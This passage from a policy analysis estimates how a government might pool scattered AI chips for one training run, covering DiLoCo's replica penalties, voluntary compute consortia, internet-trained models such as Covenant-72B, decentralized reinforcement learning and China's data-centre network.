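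These figures are weak evidence about large models. Reddy measured the 5 bits and the 2 per cent on a network with 22,000 parameters, and all the results come from simulated links. The language model had 70 million parameters and tolerated 1-bit updates, but its training stopped at an early stage. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's much longer run, 1-bit updates failed badly. A government planning a real run would have more reason to rely on the team's 4-bit result.

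Reddy also found that small errors could build up, slowly moving the replicas apart, if each site received a slightly different version of the shared update. With 4-bit updates, the increase in error grew from 1.8 per cent after 40 rounds to 86 per cent after 640. This increase disappeared, with no added overhead, when the central computer applied to its own copy the same rounded update it sent to the sites.

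### The price of adding replicas

Charles and colleagues provide the best data on how much quality DiLoCo loses as the number of replicas grows. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, mostly using one, two, four or eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. For the model with 550 million parameters, loss rose 2 per cent, from 2.645 with one replica to 2.698 with eight. Such small differences matter because reducing a model's loss by even 1 per cent takes a lot of computing.

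Their results make it possible to convert loss into computing. Each model had 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the computing for a run grows with the square of the model's size. In their fit for one replica, loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.0961, and therefore to computing to the power −0.048. Since 1 ÷ 0.048 is about 20.8, the conversion is:

penalty = (loss with n replicas ÷ loss with one replica)^20.8

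For the model with 550 million parameters, this gives (2.698 ÷ 2.645)^20.8 ≈ 1.5. Eight replicas would need about 1.5 times as much computing to match one, so splitting the run wastes about a third of the computing. Epoch AI reached the same figure from these data. The penalties for several of the models are:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.26 |
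| 180 million | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| 550 million | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 1.10 | not tested |

The single replica in this comparison also uses the outer optimizer, which reduced loss by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters even without a second site. A project with one large cluster could use it too, so this is the fairest baseline for measuring how much splitting a run raises loss. The penalties are smaller when compared with ordinary data parallelism, and two replicas had slightly lower loss than it did at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

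The penalty shrinks as models grow, but it is uncertain how far this trend continues. The fitted curves imply that four replicas should overtake ordinary data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters, but four replicas still did about 0.3 per cent worse when Charles and colleagues trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The formula that converts a gap in loss into extra computing could also underestimate the computing needed for very large models, because closing the same gap will take more if loss levels off as models grow.

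Most of the favourable results come from Google. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), which applied the method to a small open-source chatbot project, found that it did worse than ordinary data parallelism even in pretraining. The team attributes the difference to how well each group made the method work in pretraining. If that is right, a hurried project whose engineers had no time to tune the settings could also get a worse result than Google's. However, Charles and colleagues found that the best step size for the outer optimizer hardly depends on the size of the model, so engineers can find it with experiments on small models.

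Training with more replicas gives worse results partly because the replicas' changes to the model point in different directions. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the changes from any two replicas are almost at right angles. Averaging n such changes of equal length gives a change only about 1/√n as long, so with 16 replicas the shared model would move only about a quarter as far as each replica did. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them. With 16 replicas, this raised a small model's average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The correction did not remove the whole penalty, since the same model scored 37.6 with eight replicas.

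### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

For a national pool, the number of replicas matters more than the distance between them. Epoch AI extends the pattern by assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. This gives a penalty factor of about 1.4 for five replicas, 2.4 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI calls the last figure naive because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas.

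If each site in the five-site ring trained one replica, the penalty would be a factor of about 1.4 by Epoch AI's rule, or a little over 1.1 if the result for four replicas at 10 billion parameters holds for larger models. The ring's 4.35 million H100e would then be equivalent to 3.2 to 3.9 million at a single site, about three to three and a half times what Colossus 2 has. If the same chips were spread over 10,000 small sites with one replica each, they would be equivalent to only about 0.7 million, less than Colossus 2 has.

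The original experiments suggest that very large numbers of replicas could be even less useful. Going from eight replicas to 64 took eight times the computing but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. Much of that waste probably came from exceeding the critical batch size, which would affect synchronous training as well. DiLoCo does tolerate larger batches. In the fit by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size roughly doubles between one replica and eight, which would let a pool use more chips at once.

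Small sites may also have too little memory. Every replica has to hold the whole model and the optimizer's records, which take up about twice as much space as the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the total is 6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 75 H100s before any training begins. A site with a few dozen chips would have to split such a model with other sites, which requires much faster links.

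A government can reduce the number of replicas by combining the two approaches. If several sites in one region already have fast fibre between them, they can train a single replica synchronously and use DiLoCo only to exchange updates with other regions. A pool of 23 sites could then have four or five replicas instead of 23, and would need dedicated fibre only within each region, where distances are short.

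### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original method, all sites wait for the slowest one at the end of every round, and a failure at one site can stop the whole run. In Google's April 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, each replica of the model, called a learner, trains continuously without waiting for the others. A separate program on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time, combines the versions from whichever learners are ready, and sends the result back. The program can continue with just one learner, but it normally uses any spare time to wait briefly for others.

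When the program combines the learners' versions, it gives more weight to those that have processed more data:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A learner that takes half the normal number of steps with normal-sized batches gets half the normal weight, while one that takes the full number of steps with half-sized batches gets a quarter. A small site in a pool would therefore have more influence if it took fewer steps with larger batches.

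Google tested the method on a model of 12 billion parameters, with eight learners spread across the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Even so, each exchange finished within one training step, and the run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre.

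Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than one using conventional synchronization. This is weak evidence of how a well-planned national pool would perform, because Google made no effort to give the conventional run enough bandwidth. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" in its paper. Over a suitable link, Nvidia's synchronous run between Chicago and Virginia lost less than 4 per cent of its speed. Google's experiment better supports the idea that a project could start training over the connections it already has.

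The team also compared quality by training other models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests with eight learners and 70.1 per cent with ordinary data parallelism. On image tests the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead on text (68.0 against 67.8) and slightly behind on images (55.3 against 56.2). Sparse models, the type in Epoch AI's fibre design, also gave similar results with both methods. These tests are too noisy to detect a computing penalty of 10 or 20 per cent, so they do not contradict the more precise measurements of loss.

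### Failures and late arrivals

The team simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, roughly as many as the five-site ring might have. It assumed that each chip failed about once a year, so a chip failed every 26 seconds. Eight learners achieved 88 per cent of the useful work possible without failures. Data parallelism achieved 27 per cent if every failure stopped the whole run, and 58 per cent if the software could continue with the remaining chips. Douillard's article shows only the 27 per cent figure, but 58 per cent is the fairer comparison because Google already used such software to train Gemini 2.5.

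Real chips may also be more reliable than the simulated ones. Interruptions in Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B averaged about one per GPU every five and a half years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 210,000 of the simulated ones. The team's results for similar numbers of chips suggest that data parallelism would then achieve about 85 per cent of the possible work and eight learners about 97 per cent. This is still a useful gain, but the penalty from splitting the run could cancel it out.

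A more important benefit for a government is that sites can join after training has started. In one experiment the team began with four learners and at times added as many as 12 more. With the same total computing, the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time, compared with 80 per cent for data parallelism. The model was about equally good. A national project could begin at two or three sites and add others as engineers prepared them. If a court returned a site to its owner, training could continue at the others.

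Joining takes a lot of bandwidth for a short time. A new learner has to copy the model and the optimizer's records from an existing learner, which comes to 48 trillion bits for a model with a trillion parameters. The team requires the copy to arrive within one round, which was 24 steps in its experiments. With 10-second steps, that would take 200 gigabits per second, many times more than training needs. Longer rounds would allow a slower link.

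A pool might also leave part of each site to its owner's customers. The exchanges between sites could then slow down services running on the same machines. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) addresses this by letting a scheduler postpone exchanges that would disturb other users. This could help a government use companies' spare capacity without shutting down their products.

### Training on several kinds of chips

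DiLoCo makes it easier to combine different chips because the sites have to agree on much less than in synchronous training. A site can divide the model among its chips in its own way, use its own software and keep most of its optimizer's records to itself. It only has to send its changes in a common format. The main types still differ a great deal, as their makers' specifications show:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Smallest floating-point format for training | Maker's software |
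|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 8-bit | CUDA |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.46 | 95 GB | 16-bit | XLA |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 96 GB | 8-bit | Neuron |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about a third | 64 GB | 16-bit | CANN |

Differences in chip speed are the easiest to handle, because only the speed of a whole replica matters. A site with 15,000 Trainium2 chips or 22,000 TPU v5p chips has about the same peak speed as one with 10,000 H100s. Engineers can handle differences in memory similarly, by spreading each replica over more chips when each chip has less memory.

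Google has shown that a single training run can combine two generations of its own chips. It trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight learners, four using TPU v5p chips and four using TPU v6e. The slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added random delays. When all the learners waited for each other, they did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. Without waiting, they were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the program often updated the model with results from only one learner. Adding a short waiting period raised the score to 37.0 and still kept every learner busy.

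This experiment did not test the hardest part of combining chips from different companies, because both types of TPU run the same Google software, which also coordinated the learners. Adding Nvidia chips or Trainium would still require separate versions of the training program, as in a synchronous run. A small difference in how one version scaled the values within a layer could make its parameters useless to the others. Douillard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that different sites could use different types of chips, but their experiments assumed that all replicas ran at the same speed.

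Number formats could cause less obvious problems. An H100 training with 8-bit numbers rounds its results differently from a TPU using 16-bit numbers. DiLoCo should tolerate some of this, since its replicas differ anyway and regularly return to the same parameters. But averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction. If half of the replicas always rounded a certain kind of value down, half of that error would enter the shared model every round. Engineers would have to test for this before a long run, because the damage might only appear after weeks of training.

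The small experiment with three dissimilar supercomputers goes further than Google's, but its disappointing result gives little reason to expect a large project to work. A government short of time could reduce the risk by choosing a developer such as Anthropic, which already trains on several types of chips and so has much of the software that an American pool would need. The developer would still have to make the software versions for different chips work together in one run.

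### The largest runs so far

For its largest published comparison by total computing, Google trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest publicly known model from this family of methods is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and is described in a 2026 paper cited by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team. Independent participants trained it over the internet using SparseLoCo, a method related to DiLoCo that heavily compresses updates. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the computing for GPT-4.

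The five-site ring's 100-day run of 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP would be about 35,000 times larger. Its model would have tens of trillions of parameters, while Charles and colleagues measured the penalty only in models of up to 10 billion. A project that relied on DiLoCo for such a run would therefore need intermediate trials to check whether the penalty stayed small.

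## Voluntary pools of many owners' computers

Nearly all practical experience of pooling computers with different owners comes from voluntary projects. The group that trained Covenant-72B over the internet, for example, had no legal power over anyone's chips. Owners have joined such projects for reasons ranging from goodwill during a pandemic to payment in cryptocurrency. These projects are tiny compared with a national pool, but they help show which problems a government could solve by compulsion and which would remain.

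### The COVID-19 computing consortium

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, formed in March 2020, gave researchers free time on supercomputers. Its founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and two universities. Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, took the idea to the White House on 17 March, and the first project started on 26 March, as Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*.

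They managed this in nine days partly because they signed no contracts. Each member agreed to a short statement that it would provide its machines and expertise free, at its own risk and without liability to the others. The consortium started with 300 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Within several months it had 43 members, over 600 petaflops and more than 50,000 GPUs. Even if all the GPUs had been V100s, Nvidia's best data-centre GPU at the time, they would have matched only about 6,000 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic.

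Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation used for its own supercomputers. A panel of scientists judged each proposal's likely benefit, its feasibility and whether it needed a supercomputer. A second committee, with members from the organizations lending the machines, matched the project to a computer. Applicants could ask for a computer they already knew. The researchers then signed the host's usual access agreement, which typically took a day or two.

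So the consortium divided separate jobs among its machines and never ran one job on all of them. Most of the projects that Brase and colleagues describe used a single provider. A group at the University of Tennessee used two, the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud, to look for drugs that might block the virus. A team at Mount Sinai in New York made 35 billion predictions about pairs of drugs on Summit alone. The 600 petaflops were the combined capacity of dozens of systems, which no researcher could have used as one computer.

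The consortium supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. The Tennessee group identified three approved drugs that inhibited the live virus in the laboratory. But Brase and colleagues describe the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic as mixed. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did worst, because those researchers had less experience with supercomputers and struggled to get patient data. The organizers had no time to set up a common accounting system, so they had little data on how much of the capacity researchers used.

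Without contracts, the consortium could support only open, publishable work, which excluded companies' confidential drug research and would exclude a secret AI project. Lending the machines also delayed other science and added to the workload of the staff who ran them.

### A national reserve of computing

The White House wanted to prepare better for the next emergency. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) set out a plan for a standing pool, modelled partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in that fleet promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and get government business in peacetime. The computing reserve would similarly sign agreements with owners in advance, keep a list of available machines and hold an exercise at least once a year.

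Federal computing centres would buy about 20 per cent more capacity than they needed. They would use the extra capacity for their ordinary work until an emergency, when they would have to hand over a much larger share of their machines. The council put the cost of an office and the connecting software at $4 million a year, not counting the extra hardware. It suggested trying various forms of payment for commercial clouds. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells supercomputers, argued that members should not be allowed to opt out once their machines were needed in an emergency.

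An agreement of this kind could give a government AI chips without a legal fight. If companies pledged a fifth of the roughly 28 million H100e that may be running in the United States, the reserve would have 5.6 million, more than the five largest sites combined. Using them for 100 days at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost about $27 billion. But the companies would have to plan for the interruption. The pledged chips would also be useful for a single training run only if the agreement specified which sites they were at and what network links those sites had.

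The United States has not built even the modest version. In August 2024 a research institute gathered 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how the reserve would respond to a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe the reserve as "not yet an operational entity" and report that agencies lacked the legal authority to take part properly. A pilot office exists within NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Its latest listed activity is a workshop in March 2025.

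### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has more money and political support. President Trump created this AI-for-science programme by executive order on 24 November 2025. Gil, who proposed the COVID-19 consortium, now runs it at the Department of Energy. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that the programme received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year.

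The programme's computing platform mainly joins machines that the government already controls. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* describes the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and the department's own supercomputers across its national laboratories. The first funding round gave access to 342 organizations, including universities and companies as well as the laboratories.

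Those supercomputers are less powerful than the headline figure suggests. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) gives their total speed as more than 4 zettaflops (4 × 10^21 operations per second) at low precision and their power draw as about 230 MW. If the total were for 8-bit operations, it would equal 2 million H100e, but at Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips, 230 MW would support only about 270,000. The total probably counts 4-bit operations, which are faster but much harder to use for training.

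Private companies have mostly promised services. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced commitments of more than $800 million in computing time, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson. None of these commitments requires a company to connect a cluster to the laboratories' network or let the government decide what the cluster runs.

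Even if the whole $2.4 billion bought computing at $2 an hour per H100e, it would pay for about 137,000 H100e for a year, or half a per cent of the chips now running in the country. Companies have commercial reasons to contribute that much. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that they hope for future revenue. A company would be unlikely to contribute most of its chips, since it would then have little left to sell.

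### Single models trained over the internet

Training one model across different owners' machines is much harder than using the machines for separate projects. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism over such links would take 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 updates would take eight days to exchange. Groups that have trained models over the internet therefore rely on DiLoCo and similar methods, which exchange updates rarely and compress them.

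In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, one of the first of these models to reach a useful size. The largest by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, according to its developers' paper, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Computing | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
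| Chips at the peak | 112 H100s | about 160 B200s |
| Work between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Length of each exchange | 7 to 8 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82 to 84 per cent | 94.5 per cent |

Covenant-72B spent less time on exchanges, although it was seven times larger, because its participants sent far less of each update. From every 4,096 values, the software picked the 64 that had changed most. It sent each as a 2-bit number, with 12 bits to mark its position, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made an update about 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per value:

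72 billion × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes

The published bandwidth figures don't quite fit this arithmetic. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second. But each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others, about 300 gigabits in total, which would take ten minutes at that speed rather than 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would give 4 gigabits per second, more than most homes have but very little for a data centre.

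This way of exchanging updates would be awkward for a large pool, because each site's downloads grow with the number of other sites. With 1,000 sites, each would download about 2 terabytes per round. Passing the updates around a ring would help less than it does with full updates. Sites usually pick different values to send, so the combined update would grow as it travelled and lose some of the benefit of compression.

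### Strangers and quality

Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 participants did so at some point. Some might send useless updates, copy someone else's or try to damage the model, so the organizers' software tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improved the model's predictions. An update from someone who had trained on their assigned data should improve predictions more on that data than on other data, and the software penalized participants whose updates did not. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the result.

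On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The organizers kept spare participants to replace anyone who left, but this meant that almost a third of the updates went unused, and the computing behind them did nothing for the model. Low participation also forced the organizers to change the schedule in the middle of the run. They held the step size constant for 13,500 steps, about a week of training, to allow more time to get through the planned data.

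The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests. It answered 67.1 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2, but it did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and used almost twice as much data, but the newer model had better data. Nobody trained the same model on the same data at a single site, so the result can't be used to measure how much computing was wasted by splitting up the training. The model did much better than Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion parameters, whose early version scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

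Some groups also split the model itself between participants, so that a small machine needs to hold only part of it. Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on volunteers' machines, after finding a way to shrink the data passed between layers by up to 100 times. Wider layers also help, because computation grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only in proportion to it. Splitting the model could eventually let sites with a few dozen chips help train a large model, but the experiments so far are thousands of times smaller than a frontier run.

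### The gap to frontier runs

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change this gap much, since it falls within the range Epoch AI had already counted. If frontier runs grew fivefold in 2026, in line with their earlier trend, and no larger internet run has appeared, the gap is now about 5,000-fold.

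Epoch AI found that the computing used in training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. At that rate, these runs would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. More recently, Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but much of the earlier growth came from starting with very small projects.

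Epoch AI thinks the main limit is how many chips these projects can attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak in 2020. If those computers had been suitable for AI training, they could have completed a training run about the size of GPT-4's (2 × 10^25 FLOP) in 100 days.

Payment has attracted far more hardware. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* cites an estimate that Bitcoin miners used 17 GW on average in 2022, about 18 times the power Colossus 2 has. Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the idea, argues that a similar system of rewards could assemble more computing power for AI than any single company. But mining chips cannot train AI models, and miners' computers work independently, as those of Folding@home's volunteers do, so neither network has had to keep thousands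 of copies of one model synchronized.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

Some of the work of training a frontier model resembles Folding@home, because in reinforcement learning each site can produce attempts at tasks on its own. The site sends the text of its attempts and their scores, usually well under a megabyte per attempt, to a central cluster, which uses them to update the model.

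The sites' copies of the model can be slightly out of date. In asynchronous RL, the usual method for scattered chips, sites produce attempts with a version that is often two to five updates old. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the central cluster updates it every ten minutes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a new copy at 16 bits per parameter takes 27 minutes to arrive, so it would be about three updates old when the site started using it. The same connection would be far too slow for ordinary synchronized pretraining.

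Prime Intellect tested this approach in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed. The machines that produced attempts used about four times as much computing as those that trained the model, partly because the software threw away groups of attempts that all scored the same, since identical scores give no information about which answers were better.

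Epoch AI calls INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized RL run as of December 2025. At the same four-to-one ratio, Colossus 2 could train a model on attempts from 4.4 million H100e elsewhere. The other four of the five largest American sites have only 3.2 million in total, so a government could use all four this way without building new fibre. It could also add smaller sites, because producing attempts requires less memory than training. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, producing attempts requires the memory of 25 H100s plus some working space, while training requires the memory of 75.

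Slower chips are also more useful here, because a model writing an answer spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. A chip with fast memory can therefore do well even if its arithmetic is slow. Different types of chips still round numbers differently, so their attempts differ slightly from those the central cluster would have produced. These differences are easier to correct than errors in the model's parameters, because engineers can check a site's attempts before using them.

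The evidence from INTELLECT-2 is limited. The model was small by frontier standards, and the ratio depends heavily on the task and on how many attempts the software discards. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger RL project, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster, so the company apparently prefers to train in one place when it can get enough chips there.

How much this would help a national project depends on how developers divide their computing, which they rarely publish. In its July 2025 presentation of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL took about as much computing as pretraining. If that were typical, and four fifths of the RL computing went into producing attempts, about 40 per cent of the whole run could take place on scattered chips. The estimate is rough, and the share could be higher now that developers rely more on RL. Serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's computing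 in 2025, could also move to small sites.

### Obstacles that compulsion would remove

Every voluntary pool has had to find enough chips, a problem a government could largely solve with its legal powers. Covenant-72B's participants together had fewer than 400 H100e at a time, while the five largest American sites have 4.35 million. A government could also set the number of chips before training began, so engineers would not have to change the schedule when participants lost interest.

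The government could pay owners by the hour, which is simpler than rewarding each useful update. It would also need much less protection against cheating, since it would know who ran each site. The tests from the Covenant-72B run would still be worth keeping, because a faulty chip can produce wrong results without crashing and an engineer who opposed the project could sabotage it. Testing a sample of updates would take little computing time compared with weeks of spoiled training.

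Mixed hardware would be a bigger problem for a government that took every chip it could find than it has been for volunteers, because the government would have to sort the chips itself. The COVID-19 consortium avoided the problem by giving each project a suitable machine. The Covenant-72B run accepted strangers but required them all to have the same type of GPU. When the government asked for advice on the computing reserve, the consortium's executive committee listed the variety of machines and providers as a barrier.

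Machines would still fail, even if their owners could no longer withdraw them at will. Covenant-72B handled departures by keeping about seven more participants active than it used in an average round. This held back few GPUs because each participant had only eight, but holding back a third of a national pool would leave millions of H100e out of the run. A government would do better to let training continue with fewer sites when one failed, as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo does.

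Poor connections would matter less than in the volunteer projects, because even an ordinary data centre has a much better connection than a home. For pretraining, a government would still have to choose between building fibre and accepting the losses from infrequent synchronization. It would also need people to prepare each site. Brase and colleagues found that making the machines usable took "substantial time and effort", even though the owners had volunteered them and the researchers could often choose a system they already knew.

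## China's attempt to join its data centres into one network

China is the only large country whose government has set out to join public and private data centres across its territory into one national network. It has a stronger reason to pool chips than the United States, because American export controls leave it with far fewer. Its chips also come from many makers and are spread across many owners and sites.

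### How many chips China has

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad by about the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers (Huawei 701,000, others 204,000) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
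| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

His colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing the country's models need. ChinaTalk treats this second method as a cross-check, since it involves even more guesswork.

The rented chips would be hard to include in a national pool. Most are in Southeast Asia, and foreign companies own many of them, so the Chinese government could not requisition them and the United States might cut off access in a crisis. Because of latency, Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. That is probably right, because even the latency between the American coasts would add less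 than 1 per cent to the time each update of a large model takes.

That leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or an eighth of the chips sold to the United States by the same date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, which would raise the total to 2 million. Its smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

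The Chinese government's own total was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, but the announcement did not specify the number format. The total is about 2.2 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, but only 1.1 million if they are 8-bit. The 16-bit reading fits better because an earlier official total, 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, would then be 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's count. That earlier total comes from an official speech cited by the reader who questioned Zakaria's point about latency.

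On that reading, China had about 2.2 million H100e in the middle of 2026. If the stock grew as fast in the second half of the year as in the first, it would reach 3 million by the end of December, about a ninth of the 28 million that may be running in the United States.

Nvidia supplied about half of the computing power in China and Huawei nearly two fifths. Nine smaller Chinese makers supplied almost all the rest. The largest of the nine, Alibaba's chip business, had sold about 470,000 chips, which together have only as much computing power as 70,000 H100s.

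The Nvidia half includes 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H100, but its memory is fast, so it is good at inference and poor at training. The Nvidia half also includes smuggled chips, many of which are much better for training. But Nvidia would not service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well Chinese engineers could keep a large cluster of them running.

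There is less information about owners. Epoch AI counts all Chinese owners as one group, and notes that this does not mean the government owns the chips. Huawei owns the chips in its own data centres. The three big telephone companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, belong to the state and rent out computing, so the government could simply instruct them to pool their chips. It would have to persuade or compel private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to do so.

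### Small sites by American standards

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026, about 7 per cent of what Colossus 2 has. Of the other large Chinese sites they examined, only Huawei's campus in Wuhu and VNET's in Ulanqab probably match or slightly exceed it.

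Cottier and Bye worked from satellite photographs. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its servers can use. Blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e), and 8,000 of the older 910B.

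The method gives a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top figure is 13 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that another building will open in December 2026 and one more in early 2028, bringing the site to 141,000 H100e.

Horinger has about 4 per cent of China's chips, the same share as Colossus 2 has of America's. China's chips are therefore not unusually dispersed for a country with its total, but every site is much smaller. China's three biggest known sites have perhaps 250,000 H100e between them, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 has, so a Chinese pool would have to join many sites to match one large American cluster.

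Huawei's chips also use more electricity. Horinger's servers need about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. China can supply that power more easily than most countries, and its government based much of its data centre policy on this advantage.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In 2022 about 80 per cent of China's computing was in the east, while 70 per cent of its renewable energy was in the west. That year the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, started a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It named eight hubs for new data centres. Three are in the east: Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei; the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai; and the Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau area. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing in the south-west. The others are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner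 Mongolia, which are poorer and have cheap power, cheap land or cool weather.

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes a plan to send energy-intensive computing west and keep work that needed an instant response near users in the east. The planners also hoped the data centres would bring investment and skilled jobs to poorer provinces.

Cheap electricity mattered less than the planners expected. The NDRC said electricity could make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs, but operating costs are small next to the price of AI chips and buildings. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* cites an estimate that electricity accounts for about 5 per cent of the total cost of a 400 MW site over three years. The electricity to run Horinger's 170 MW of servers continuously would cost about $75 million a year at Inner Mongolia's price of about $0.05 per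 kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip.

The government began connecting data centres at about the same time. An early version of the network, called China Computing Net, admitted centres in Guangdong, Sichuan and Guizhou as its first provincial members. Feng reported in *China’s national computing power network accepts first provinces* that it coordinated just over 3 exaflops. If these were 16-bit operations, the whole network had as much computing power as 3,000 H100s.

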